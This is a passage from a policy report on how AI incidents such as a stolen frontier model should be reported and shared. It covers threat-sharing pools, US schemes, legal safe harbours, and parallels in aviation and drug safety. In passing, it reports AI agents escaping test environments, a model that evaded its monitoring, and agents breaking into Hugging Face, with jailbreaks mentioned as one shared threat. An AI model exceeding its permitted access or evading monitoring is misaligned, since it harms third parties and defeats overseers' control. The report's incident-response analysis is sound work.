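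At midnight, the developer confirms that the model's weights have been stolen. Nobody has confirmed containment, and the model can attack a hospital network. These facts should trigger immediate escalation, with 36 hours left. The developer's confirmation is also a second check on the provider's alarm, based on different evidence, so this report is much more likely to be real than one that has passed only one check.

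The order of the framework's questions should be fixed first. Its first question is whether AI was a cause, but a human thief may have copied the files without any help from AI. An official who read the question strictly could dismiss the theft before reaching the trigger written for it. This is clearly unintended, and putting the immediate triggers first would prevent it.

By noon on Sunday, there are several reasons to escalate. The immediate trigger still applies, the disruption of a hospital network may well reach level 4, and stopping the attack requires help from other countries. But the lost time can't be recovered, and an official who has only the hospital's report may still be unsure whether AI is involved. It will also be hard to judge whether the hospital's country can cope alone. WHO members report every year on their capacity to handle health emergencies, but Gomez and colleagues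 found no equivalent for AI.

If the provider had cut off the transfer on Friday before the thief got a usable copy, the theft would have been a near miss. It would pass both parts of the near-miss question, since the harm could have been severe and the same method might work on other developers. But that question is meant for events outside the three immediate triggers, so it is unclear whether a failed theft would lead to an alert. It should, because the thief may try another developer next.

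## Pooling warnings among companies

If the thief in the weekend case may try another developer next, that developer needs the warning at least as urgently as any government. It could search its own logs for the thief's addresses within the hour. But to warn it, the first company would have to admit to a competitor that its most valuable asset had been stolen.

Companies in many industries exchange security warnings through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a member-run body for their sector. Frontier developers have a smaller arrangement of their own, and the US government has tried several times to create a larger one.

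### How an ISAC works

Companies join an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), usually for a fee, and accept its confidentiality rules. A member that sees an attack sends the ISAC's analysts the technical traces, such as the addresses the intruder used or a copy of the malicious program. The analysts check the report, compare it with other members' reports, remove the sender's name if asked, and warn the other members. The comparison is the most important step because an oddity in one company's logs may match a confirmed attack on another.

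ISACs also exchange intelligence with each other through a national council and have established routes for passing sensitive material to and from the government, according to *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, a post by the technology sector's ISAC (IT-ISAC). A cloud provider's warning could therefore reach hospitals through the health sector's ISAC. But the hospital in the weekend theft would have to be a member, and a hospital abroad may well not be.

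The sender limits onward sharing with a label. Most ISACs use the Traffic Light Protocol, which has five.

| Label | Who may see the information | Effect in the weekend theft |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the people who receive it directly | The ISAC's duty officer can't forward it |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Another developer can search its logs but can't tell its customers |
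| AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need to know | A cloud provider can warn the customers at risk |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | Security teams in other countries can have it |
| CLEAR | Anyone | The hospital can have it, and so can the thief |

WaterISAC, the water utilities' ISAC, labeled its notice *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026) CLEAR because it only relays public news. By convention, a recipient who wants to share a notice more widely than its label allows has to ask the sender, which could take hours at 3 a.m. on Saturday. The developer should therefore split its notice in two, one labeled GREEN with the addresses that others need to search for and one labeled RED with the weakness that let the thief in.

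### The banks' ISAC

The main precedent is FS-ISAC, which serves the financial sector. In 1998, President Bill Clinton asked the owners of critical infrastructure to set up such bodies, and the banks started theirs the following year. It began with American firms, admitted firms from other countries more than a decade later, and now has thousands of members in more than 70 countries. Members can submit reports anonymously. Since 2014, American bank regulators have recommended that institutions of all sizes take part.

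The evidence that pooling warnings works is mostly anecdotal. After thieves stole card data from the payment processor Heartland, the company used a new council within FS-ISAC in 2009 to give its competitors copies of the malicious software used in the theft. In 2012 and 2013, attackers flooded the websites of large American banks with waves of traffic. The banks used FS-ISAC to compare what they were seeing, so those attacked later had a better idea of what to block. Nobody can say how much damage this prevented, since the banks were also buying better defences.

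In 2018, FS-ISAC also opened a separate forum where central banks, regulators and supervisors from many countries exchange threat information. A pool run by companies can therefore supply information to officials from several governments, although this forum does not declare emergencies.

Anonymity would be harder to copy. A report from one of several thousand banks is difficult to trace, but if an AI pool has six members and one reports the theft of a model that can attack hospital networks, the other five will probably guess which company the report came from.

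### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum have had a pool since March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all of them signed a voluntary agreement, which covers three categories of information:

- vulnerabilities, meaning flaws in models, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) or poisoned training data
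- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, with details of who is attacking and how
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously

Members share information for the narrow purpose of managing serious risks to national security and public safety. The weekend theft clearly falls under threats. The 2026 cases in which several developers' models reached the internet from test environments are a less natural fit, because the fault was in the equipment around the model.

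Members use the information they receive to protect their own models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, they have also used the agreement to write guidance and build test datasets on biology and cyber security requests that could serve legitimate or harmful ends. The Forum reports that members have exchanged information in the agreed categories, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this helped them improve security. It does not give the number of warnings, the typical delay or an example of an attack that a warning stopped. The agreement has evidently produced useful exchanges among researchers, but outsiders cannot judge whether it would work at night or on a weekend.

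The break-ins by members' models in 2026 are not encouraging. Google's case happened in May. If Google knew about it then, a warning might have prompted other members to check their test environments before the summer, but there is no public sign that it gave one.

In April 2026, three members turned to the Forum for a more commercial purpose. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) describes a plan by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share information about Chinese-linked "distillation", in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. They intend to detect such copying together and report it publicly. Sharing helps because a customer blocked by one developer can open an account with another. But distillation doesn't give the copier the model's weights, so experience with it only partly prepares the companies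 for a theft of weights. FDD expects antitrust law to make the companies cautious about sharing information even about distillation.

The Forum intends to start a pilot with companies outside its membership, beginning with other frontier developers. It also plans to set up secure channels with governments "as needed", but has not described a channel to any particular government. It wants its procedures to fit with incident reporting.

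Many of the companies that would matter in an emergency are outside the agreement, including xAI, all the Chinese and European developers, the smaller cloud providers, testers such as Irregular, and Hugging Face. If there had been a pool open to victims, Hugging Face could have used it to ask all developers whether they recognised the server name it had found, which might have identified OpenAI sooner.

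### What the US government has built

The government has four schemes that might take in companies' warnings, and none was designed for the weekend theft.

The oldest is a playbook that CISA released in January 2025 for the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its programme for planning and responding with companies. The playbook explains how partners can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which protections apply, and what CISA does with a report. It also provides for collaboration with international partners. It is the closest fit because it deals with incidents as they happen, but it relies on a depleted CISA. An industry source told Axios in May that CISA employees no longer seemed empowered to work with companies as they used to.

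The second scheme is an ISAC for AI, which the Trump administration proposed in July 2025 and assigned to the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's cyber office. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. According to Cybersecurity Dive, AI companies would probably use it to exchange warnings and brief the government, which could then alert other businesses. In February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen said a draft memo with several options was circulating among agencies, but there was no timeline. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) quotes him describing the work as an "ongoing policy dialogue". More than 16 months after the proposal, the AI-ISAC does not appear to have opened.

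ANCHOR-CI, CISA's new framework of advisory councils, allows cross-sector councils on emerging threats. A former CISA employee, writing in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, thinks these councils matter most and gives AI threats as one possible subject. Such a council could agree on procedures in advance, such as who calls whom after model weights are stolen. It would be a poor place to raise the alarm, since its members meet to give advice and its records remain subject to freedom of information requests.

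The fourth scheme, Gold Eagle, is a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse with CISA and the National Security Agency, and it opened in mid-July. AI models now find flaws faster than programmers can fix them. Gold Eagle is meant to collect reports of flaws, remove duplicates, check which are real, and get the most urgent fixes to the people who need them. Participation is voluntary, and anyone can report a flaw. The administration has not named the AI companies taking part, though Anthropic has said it would participate, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

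Gold Eagle does not handle attacks in progress. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, tells companies to keep reporting those through existing incident channels. In the weekend case, once the developer has found the software flaw that let the thief in, it could report the flaw through Gold Eagle.

| Scheme | What it handles | Status in December 2026 | Use in the weekend theft |
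|---|---|---|---|
| CISA playbook | AI incidents and vulnerabilities, shared voluntarily | Published, but CISA is short of staff | A route to CISA on Friday night, if someone answers |
| AI-ISAC | Threats to and from AI, across sectors | Planned, with no public opening date | None yet |
| ANCHOR-CI | Advice and planning | In operation since July | Agreeing on procedures beforehand |
| Gold Eagle | Software flaws and their fixes | In operation since July | Reporting the flaw afterwards |

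A new body may change this division of labour. In October, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators. Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reported that CISA was absent from the announcement and from public discussion of the task force a month later. Experts warned that without CISA, the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. On 12 November, the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). An operator that wants to report such an attack today has several possible recipients and no obvious first choice.

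### A new ISAC or the existing ones?

IT-ISAC opposes a new body. It argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up an ISAC for phishing. Existing ISACs already discuss AI threats, and each knows how an attack would affect its own sector. The government can already share any intelligence about such threats through them. IT-ISAC would lose some of its role to a new body, but its argument is a good one for attacks on ordinary companies, because a bank that receives a fraudulent email needs much the same advice whether a person or a model wrote it.

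The argument is weaker for emergencies that begin inside a developer. Members of existing ISACs are mostly potential victims, and few of them could judge what a thief could do with a particular stolen model, or whether a model that evaded its monitoring is likely to do so again. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, said in CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* that the government could probably copy some existing channels to handle AI threats, but that AI might also produce threats that need something different.

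Andersen's main worry was a government body that duplicates what industry already does, according to CyberScoop's *What’s next for DHS’s forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel*. Parallel bodies have since multiplied. The Linux Foundation, Chainguard, and IBM with Red Hat have each started a project to coordinate work on software flaws. In August, an alliance linked to Nvidia announced another pool, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, expects that for each flaw there will be "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". That may be tolerable for a software flaw, but a developer with 36 hours can't spend the first few working out whom to tell.

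The best arrangement is probably a small pool for frontier developers, the cloud providers that hold their model weights, and the main testers, with a permanent link to the existing ISACs. The pool would work out what has happened to the model, and the health ISAC would turn those findings into advice hospitals can use. The Forum's agreement could be the starting point, because its members include three of the largest cloud providers and have already settled the legal terms, which took a long time. The Forum announced the agreement 20 months after receiving its mandate to share information in July 2023.

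### How pools fail

Companies have a reason to receive warnings without sharing their own. Suppose one of six developers discovers a new kind of attack. If it warns the others, it loses 10 units in staff time and embarrassment, while the other five gain 4 each, or 20 in total. Sharing therefore benefits the company only if it expects at least three equally useful warnings in return. If anonymity reduces its loss to 3, one such warning is enough.

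Pooling works for routine threats because members can return the favor every month. A theft of weights is so rare that a victim who reports one may never get a warning in return, and reporting it is far more embarrassing. Members should therefore agree in advance to report a few events, such as a confirmed theft, to the pool within an hour. Fear of lawsuits and antitrust claims also discourages reporting, and the 2015 law that gives American companies some protection was close to expiring again in November.

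Slow vetting is the second weakness. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, warned that the Carnegie Mellon team handling Gold Eagle's reports had too few analysts and that reports might wait weeks or months (Cybersecurity Dive, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026). In September, CISA replaced the Carnegie Mellon reporting platform with one that it hosts itself (French, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, 2026). The new platform automates more of the work, but CISA is itself depleted, so the move doesn't obviously solve the shortage of analysts. An emergency pool could avoid the queue by sending the first notice to all members, marked as unconfirmed, while its analysts check it.

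Moussouris also called a central store of unfixed flaws a "juicy target" for hackers. A pool that records which developers have intruders in their systems would be at least as attractive, so it should delete the technical details once members have acted on them.

Money can also bias the warnings a pool issues. The Multi-State ISAC, which serves American state and local governments, has had to adjust to changes in its federal support. It is now in a pilot that uses OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). Many local governments have fewer than five security staff, so the help is probably welcome. But an ISAC that depends on one developer's tools may find it awkward to warn about that developer.

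The hardest problem to fix is that all the Forum's members are American. Their work against distillation now includes gathering evidence against Chinese companies, so neither side is likely to want a Chinese developer in the same pool soon. Yet people around the world run Chinese open models, and a thief who has stolen from a Californian developer could target one in Hangzhou next. The Forum would have no way of warning it. Chinese developers could form their own pool, and the two governments could pass urgent warnings between the pools. Companies are unlikely to do this themselves, which makes the channel between Washington and Beijing more necessary.

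### Should an industry body send alerts for its members?

A pool with a staffed desk could send warnings to governments or an international alerting body on a member's behalf, as well as informing its other members. Officials would have one familiar contact instead of a new one in every incident, and the desk could match reports from several companies. Small developers without lawyers on call at the weekend would gain the most.

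There are serious objections to pooling warnings. The competitors that govern the pool may set the threshold for an alert too high, because they all suffer when a scandal makes AI look dangerous. A foreign government may treat the warning as lobbying by American companies. If the pool removes the sender's name, the hospital's government won't know which engineer to call. The developer may also believe that it has warned the authorities when it has only told the pool, and telling the pool would not normally satisfy its own legal duties.

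Most of these objections have much less force if the pool only speeds up delivery and doesn't decide whether an alert goes out. In the weekend theft, the developer would send its prepared first notice to the pool and the authorities at the same time, soon after midnight on Friday. The pool's duty officer could forward it to the agreed government contacts without asking members for approval, and could put officials through to the developer's engineer without publishing a name. The pool would record every notice it decided not to forward, and governments could inspect that record later.

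The pool would still help most quickly by warning its own members. The thief needs powerful machines to run the stolen model and may rent them. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft know by 1 a.m. on Saturday what the model's files look like, they have 35 hours to search for a customer running it. That search might stop the attack on the hospital before any government has decided whether to send an alert.

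## Protecting companies that report

A developer that sends its first notice admits in writing that it has lost a dangerous model, before it knows whether its staff were at fault. Its lawyers will worry that a plaintiff could use the notice as evidence, a regulator could open an inquiry, and rivals could learn trade secrets. Sharing the notice with competitors might also look like collusion.

Such fears can keep a company quiet even when the legal risk is small. According to Lawfare, before 2015 companies in almost every sector held back security warnings on their lawyers' advice, sometimes when sharing them carried no real risk. The Frontier Model Forum also thinks that companies quickly share less once they expect penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage.

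### The lawsuit against OpenAI

On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law. It relies on a second state law, in effect since January, that prevents a developer from arguing that its AI acted on its own. LASST wants a court order against further break-ins, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

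Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) notes that much of the complaint draws on OpenAI's own technical report and on METR's. The complaint states, for example, that OpenAI resumed testing two days after it took a compromised tool offline. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the plaintiff, LASST, alleges that people at OpenAI caused the break-in knowingly or "in willful blindness". Dates like these help a plaintiff show who knew what.

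Most of OpenAI's legal exposure came from the break-in itself. Hugging Face had its own logs and could have sued, and a court could then have ordered OpenAI to produce its records. LASST's founder said the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not. OpenAI's publications added enough detail for an outsider to write a complaint. Because they were public, a rule protecting confidential notices to governments would not have kept them out of the case.

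The same distinction applies to the weekend theft.

| Worry | What the theft creates anyway | What the notice can add |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Harm to the hospital, and logs that a court can demand | An early written account that may contain mistakes, and a plaintiff who knows where to look |
| Regulators | Any breach of a security duty | An authority that finds out, and finds out sooner |
| Trade secrets | A thief who has the weights | Details of the model and its defences in more hands |
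| Collusion | Nothing | Contact between competitors |

Companies that don't report also face legal risk. Bot Mutiny reports that British Columbia is suing OpenAI and Sam Altman over the Canadian school shooting, on the grounds that a warning to the police could have prevented it. A company also cannot escape lawsuits by filing fewer notices. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that four advocacy groups asked a court in November to stop five AI companies from developing new models, citing the companies' own public statements about catastrophic risk.

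### The 2015 information-sharing law

The main American protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 ("the 2015 law" here, to avoid confusion with the agency CISA). It allows companies to exchange "cyber threat indicators" with each other and with the federal government, even when another law would otherwise forbid it. An indicator can be a technical trace of an attack, a method of getting past a defence, or a description of what an attacker took. The developer's notice about its weights should therefore qualify, provided the developer removes personal information unrelated to the threat.

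The law gives a company that shares an indicator several protections:

- Courts must promptly dismiss a lawsuit over the act of sharing, under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024).
- Exchanging indicators with competitors for security purposes does not violate federal or state antitrust law.
- Giving an indicator to the federal government does not waive trade secret protection or legal privilege, and the public cannot obtain it through a freedom of information request.
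- Regulators cannot use it to punish the company's lawful activities, though they may use it when writing cyber security rules, as the text on GovInfo shows.

None of this protects the developer from a lawsuit over the theft. The 2015 law would not help, for example, if a patient's family sued because the developer guarded the weights badly.

The protection against lawsuits also depends on where the notice goes. A company sharing an indicator with the federal government generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's channel, which CISA runs. There are exceptions for follow-up conversations about an indicator already shared and for talks with the company's own federal regulator. A developer that calls only CAISI or the Treasury may therefore lack this protection, so it should send the notice to CISA first and then call the others.

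The law is also limited to cyber security. If a model gave someone expert help with a biological weapon without any attack on a computer system, the law would probably not cover the developer's warning.

### A law that keeps expiring

Congress gave the 2015 law an end date and has struggled to extend it. The law expired on 30 September 2025, leaving companies without its protections from lawsuits, antitrust claims and disclosure, as Mayer Brown (2025) had warned. Congress revived it in November, let it lapse again at the end of January 2026, and restored it on 3 February. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* notes that this renewal was retroactive, but a company deciding whether to send a warning during a lapse can't count on Congress to make the next renewal retroactive too.

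A stopgap keeps the cyber threat-sharing law in force until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension through 2035. Senator Rand Paul insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). The expiry date had not changed by 23 November, when *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) appeared.

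That date is a Friday. If the weekend theft happened then, the developer would confirm it at 7 p.m. in Washington, probably a few hours before the law expires. The first notice would stay protected, because the law continues to cover information that companies shared before it expired. Without a renewal, the law would not protect Saturday's updates, which would probably contain the details the hospital needs.

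### Protections in other laws

ANCHOR-CI, the new framework for CISA's advisory councils, does not fill this gap. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the framework omits its predecessor's liability protections, which executives had relied on to discuss incidents in a group. This is another reason not to raise the alarm in a council meeting.

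The reporting laws have their own rules, and they differ a lot.

| Law | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA | No lawsuit can rest solely on the report. Courts and regulators can't use the report, or drafts made only to prepare it, as evidence. | Mandatory reports start only with CISA's final rule. Logs and other ordinary records remain available to courts. |
| California's SB 53 | The public can't obtain incident reports under the state's public records law. Officials must strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing a report on. | Nothing stops the state from acting on a report, or a court from ordering the developer to hand over its copy. |
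| EU AI Act | Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, request only what is strictly necessary, and delete it once they no longer need it. | The AI Office can use a report to investigate the developer that sent it. |
| NIS2 | Notifying an authority does not in itself increase a company's liability. | The authority can still penalise poor security. |

SB 53 offers companies confidentiality, which is weaker protection than a safe harbour. It keeps their reports from journalists and rivals, but the state's attorney general, who enforces the law, may read them.

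CIRCIA comes closest to solving the evidence problem. It protects the report a company writes for the government but not the underlying facts, so a plaintiff can still get the server logs and question the engineers. Attaching an old email to the report doesn't protect the email either, because the law covers only material created solely for the report.

### When sharing looks like collusion

Antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. In a 2014 policy statement, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of cyber security information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because an attacker's address or a sample of malicious code is technical and reveals little about prices or business plans. The statement describes the two agencies' view of the law and doesn't bind private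 plaintiffs, which is one reason companies wanted the exemption that Congress passed a year later.

AI companies may want to share information that the agencies did not have in mind. A developer that tells the others what its unreleased model can do may also reveal when it plans to launch. If they all agree to delay a release or cut off the same customer, they are doing more than exchanging information, and the 2015 law expressly does not permit boycotts or market allocation. In the weekend theft, the developer can safely send cloud providers the thief's addresses, but each provider should then decide for itself whether to suspend a suspicious customer.

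The Frontier Model Forum limits its members to nine uses of shared information, all related to safety and security, such as detecting threats and testing models. This helps show that the exchange has a legitimate purpose. But the limits are contractual and bind only the members, so a court could still order the messages disclosed.

### The aviation safe harbour

The best-tested safe harbour is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made almost the same mistake and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

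The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, first tried to collect such reports itself. Pilots didn't trust an agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA paid NASA, which knows aviation but can't punish pilots, to collect them instead.

A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts read it, may call the reporter with questions, and then remove the identifying details. They stamp the date on the part of the form that has the reporter's name and send it back. If a hazard looks urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

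The stamped slip matters if the FAA discovers a violation by other means. The agency will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified.
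- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

The FAA waives only the punishment. It can still record the violation using radar data or witnesses, and an injured passenger can still sue. The FAA may not use the report itself against the pilot, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the pilot's name attached.

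NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million. The reports help identify hazards, but they are a poor measure of how common those hazards are, and NASA itself warns against using them that way. Reporting is voluntary, and someone who has broken a rule and wants the waiver has a much stronger reason to report than someone who merely saw something odd. An increase in reports may mean only that more people have heard of the system.

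An AI version would need a reporting deadline much shorter than ten days, which is fine for learning lessons but far too long for an emergency. It would also need to protect companies, whereas NASA's system mainly protects individuals. The FAA's separate programme for airlines waives fines if the airline reports a violation before the FAA learns of it, stops it immediately and agrees on a lasting fix.

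Excluding accidents would cause the most trouble. At midnight on Friday, the theft has hurt nobody, but by noon on Sunday it may be the equivalent of an accident. If developers expect to lose their protection when an incident gets worse, they have the least reason to report the incidents where a warning matters most. Protection for the notice should therefore depend on when the developer sent it, regardless of what happens afterwards. The developer would still be liable for the harm.

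### Does protection excuse negligence?

Critics can fairly object that a company that guarded its weights carelessly should not escape the consequences just by reporting the incident. With full immunity, the hospital and its patients would bear the losses from the developer's mistake, and developers would have less reason to spend money on security.

Suppose a theft would cost the developer $100 million in court if it became public, and it has a 40% chance of becoming public even if the developer doesn't report it. Without any protection, reporting the theft makes it certain to become public. If officials keep the report confidential, the chance rises only to 50%.

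| Rule | Average cost of silence | Average cost of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| No protection, no penalty for silence | $40 million | $100 million |
| Confidentiality only | $40 million | $50 million |
| Confidentiality and a $50 million penalty for a concealed theft that comes out | $60 million | $50 million |
| Full immunity for reporters | $40 million | $0 |

Reporting is the cheaper choice only in the last two rows. Full immunity leaves victims without compensation, while the combination in the third row keeps the developer liable. To make reporting cheaper, the penalty must exceed $25 million with confidentiality or $150 million without it. SB 53's maximum of $1 million is far too small in this example. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which would be more than enough for the largest companies.

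If companies are penalized for not reporting but can't tell which events count, they will report everything, so the penalty should apply only to a few clearly defined events, such as a confirmed theft of model weights. The aviation model would suit the voluntary channel for near misses. The 2015 law can't supply the penalty because it forbids the federal government to use it to demand information, according to its text on GovInfo.

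The best rule would probably limit how reported information can be used, following CIRCIA's model, and substantially penalize companies for concealing the few events that trigger an alert. A developer should keep this protection only if it preserves its logs and corrects any mistakes in its notice. Confidentiality should also expire, so that the public can eventually judge how the company and the authorities behaved.

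### What the developer can leave out

An alert is much less risky if it contains only what the recipients need. For the weekend theft, the developer could divide the facts like this.

| Subject | The alert needs | The developer can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Model | What a thief could do with it, including attacks on hospital networks | Its design, size and training methods |
| Theft | When the developer confirmed it, how certain it is, and whether the thief still has a usable copy | Which employee missed an earlier alarm |
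| Route in | The flaw, if others use the same software, but only for the software's maker and likely targets | The layout of the developer's own network |
| Trail | Addresses that received the data, and signs that someone is running a copy | The names of unrelated customers |
| Contact | An engineer's name and number, for the authorities | The company's name, in versions for hospitals and the public |
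| Blame | Nothing | Opinions on who was negligent or which law applies |

Cloud providers could search for stolen model files by size, but competitors who learned the size could work out roughly how large the model is. The developer could instead send a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that reveals nothing about its contents. However, a thief can defeat the fingerprint by changing a single byte of the file. The developer should send the fingerprint widely and give the size only to the security teams that will run the search.

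Omissions must not make the notice misleading. For example, if the developer knows that the thief took both the model's weights and the tools for running it, it must not report only the theft of the weights. It should also mark where it has withheld information so that an official can ask for it.

### Protection stops at the border

All these protections bind the courts and agencies of the state or union that enacted them. If an American official forwards the notice to the hospital's government, that government's law determines whether a journalist can obtain it, whether a court can admit it as evidence, and whether a regulator can open an inquiry.

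The 2015 law protects a developer even less if it contacts a foreign government directly. The law authorises sharing with the federal government and with "non-Federal entities", which the U.S. Code (2023) defines to exclude foreign powers. A developer can warn a private hospital abroad under the law, but one that belongs to a state health service might count as part of a foreign government. The law's antitrust exemption also doesn't bind the European Commission, so competitors that exchange warnings in Europe need a separate justification under EU competition law.

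A notice sent abroad could also be used against the developer in a U.S. lawsuit. If the notice includes analysis by the developer's lawyers, a plaintiff in California could argue that the developer gave up its legal privilege by sharing that analysis with an outsider. The 2015 law rules out that argument only for information given to the federal government.

Many international bodies have legal immunity, so a national court can't easily force them to hand over documents. But they answer to their member governments, and a member that sees a company's notice may use it in its own investigation. A promise from the body's staff doesn't bind those governments unless they have agreed to it.

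Governments can reduce the risk by writing limits on use into the agreement that creates the channel. Recipients would agree to use a notice only to prevent or contain harm, to keep it out of proceedings against the company that sent it, and to ask before passing it on. The confidentiality agreements that the AI Act requires for exchanges with foreign regulators could include these limits. Such a promise would be hard to enforce between Washington and Beijing, so an American developer would be wise to assume that Chinese officials will keep and use whatever they receive. A notice to Beijing should therefore list the addresses, describe the danger and provide a government contact, but omit the developer's name unless Chinese officials need it to stop the attack.

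## How drug companies' safety reports reach the WHO

Drug companies routinely send regulators written reports of harm that their own products may have caused, something many AI developers are afraid to do. The regulators then pass those reports abroad. This monitoring of medicines after they go on sale is called pharmacovigilance. It is necessary because trials are too small to catch very rare reactions, often exclude vulnerable patients and may end before slow effects appear (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026, *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*).

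The WHO has run an international drug monitoring programme since 1968. Its global database, VigiBase, holds reports from more than 160 countries, according to *VigiBase* (2026), a profile of the database. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, a non-profit foundation with about 200 staff, maintains VigiBase under an agreement between the WHO and the Swedish government.

### From a doctor's call to Uppsala

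Suppose that on Monday 1 June a doctor in Lisbon calls a drug company to report that a 71-year-old patient is in hospital with liver failure, two weeks after starting the company's new medicine. The doctor doesn't know whether the medicine caused it.

The company first checks that the report includes an adverse event, a suspect medicine, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. These are the minimum criteria in the European Medicines Agency (EMA)'s *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), which took effect in the EU in March 2026. ICH is the international council that writes common standards for drug regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has issued the same guideline as *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data*. "Identifiable" only means there is enough detail to show that a real person exists. The patient's age or sex will do, and a doctor who reports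 a case may stay anonymous. A caller who says that "a few patients" fell ill has not yet given the company a reportable case.

The deadline runs from "day zero", the date on which anyone at the company, or any contractor acting for it, has enough information to see that the case meets the four criteria. If an outside call centre takes the doctor's call on Monday and tells the company's safety department on Thursday, day zero is Monday. New medical information starts a new deadline for a follow-up report, but correcting a typing error does not.

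Staff then code the event and the medicine using international dictionaries, and keep the doctor's own words next to the codes. Liver failure that puts someone in hospital is "serious", as are deaths, lasting disabilities and birth defects. In the EU, the company has 15 days to report any serious case, so this report is due by 16 June. It has 90 days to report non-serious cases. In the United States, the 15-day deadline applies to events that are serious and unexpected, meaning the drug's label doesn't list them (eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*).

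The report goes electronically to EudraVigilance, the EU database that EMA runs. EudraVigilance forwards a copy to the national authority. If the doctor had called the Portuguese authority instead, it would have had the same 15 days to send the report to EudraVigilance. Since 2017, EMA has also forwarded EU reports to Uppsala, as its *Transfer of data on suspected adverse reactions to WHO* describes. In most other countries, a national centre reviews reports and then shares them with Uppsala.

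### One format for every report

All of this depends on a common electronic format, E2B(R3). Training slides by ICH (2025) describe an outer layer that identifies the sender and recipient, and messages inside it that each cover exactly one case. Each message has separate sections for the reporter, the patient, the events, test results, the medicines and a free-text account. Many of the fields use shared code lists, so a computer in Uppsala can count a Portuguese report and a Japanese report of the same reaction together without translating either.

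The receiving system sends an automatic acknowledgement of every report, which either confirms that the message was readable or lists the problems. With such a system, OpenAI would have known to phone if its email about the Medicare breach had gone unacknowledged, though an acknowledgement would not have made anyone read the email sooner.

The drug industry changes reporting formats slowly, even though it is mature. ICH published E2B(R3) in 2013, but the EU did not make it compulsory until June 2022, according to EMA's *Electronic reporting to EudraVigilance* (2026). VigiBase still stores reports in the previous version. ICH supplies rules and a tool for converting between the two. Anyone designing an AI form should plan for conversion between versions from the start, because the first version will probably be wrong.

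### How analysts find a signal

One report of liver failure proves little, since people also get liver failure without taking the medicine. Analysts look for a signal, meaning information that suggests a medicine may be causing an event and that somebody should investigate. They usually compare the number of reports that mention both the medicine and the event with the number they would expect if the two were unrelated.

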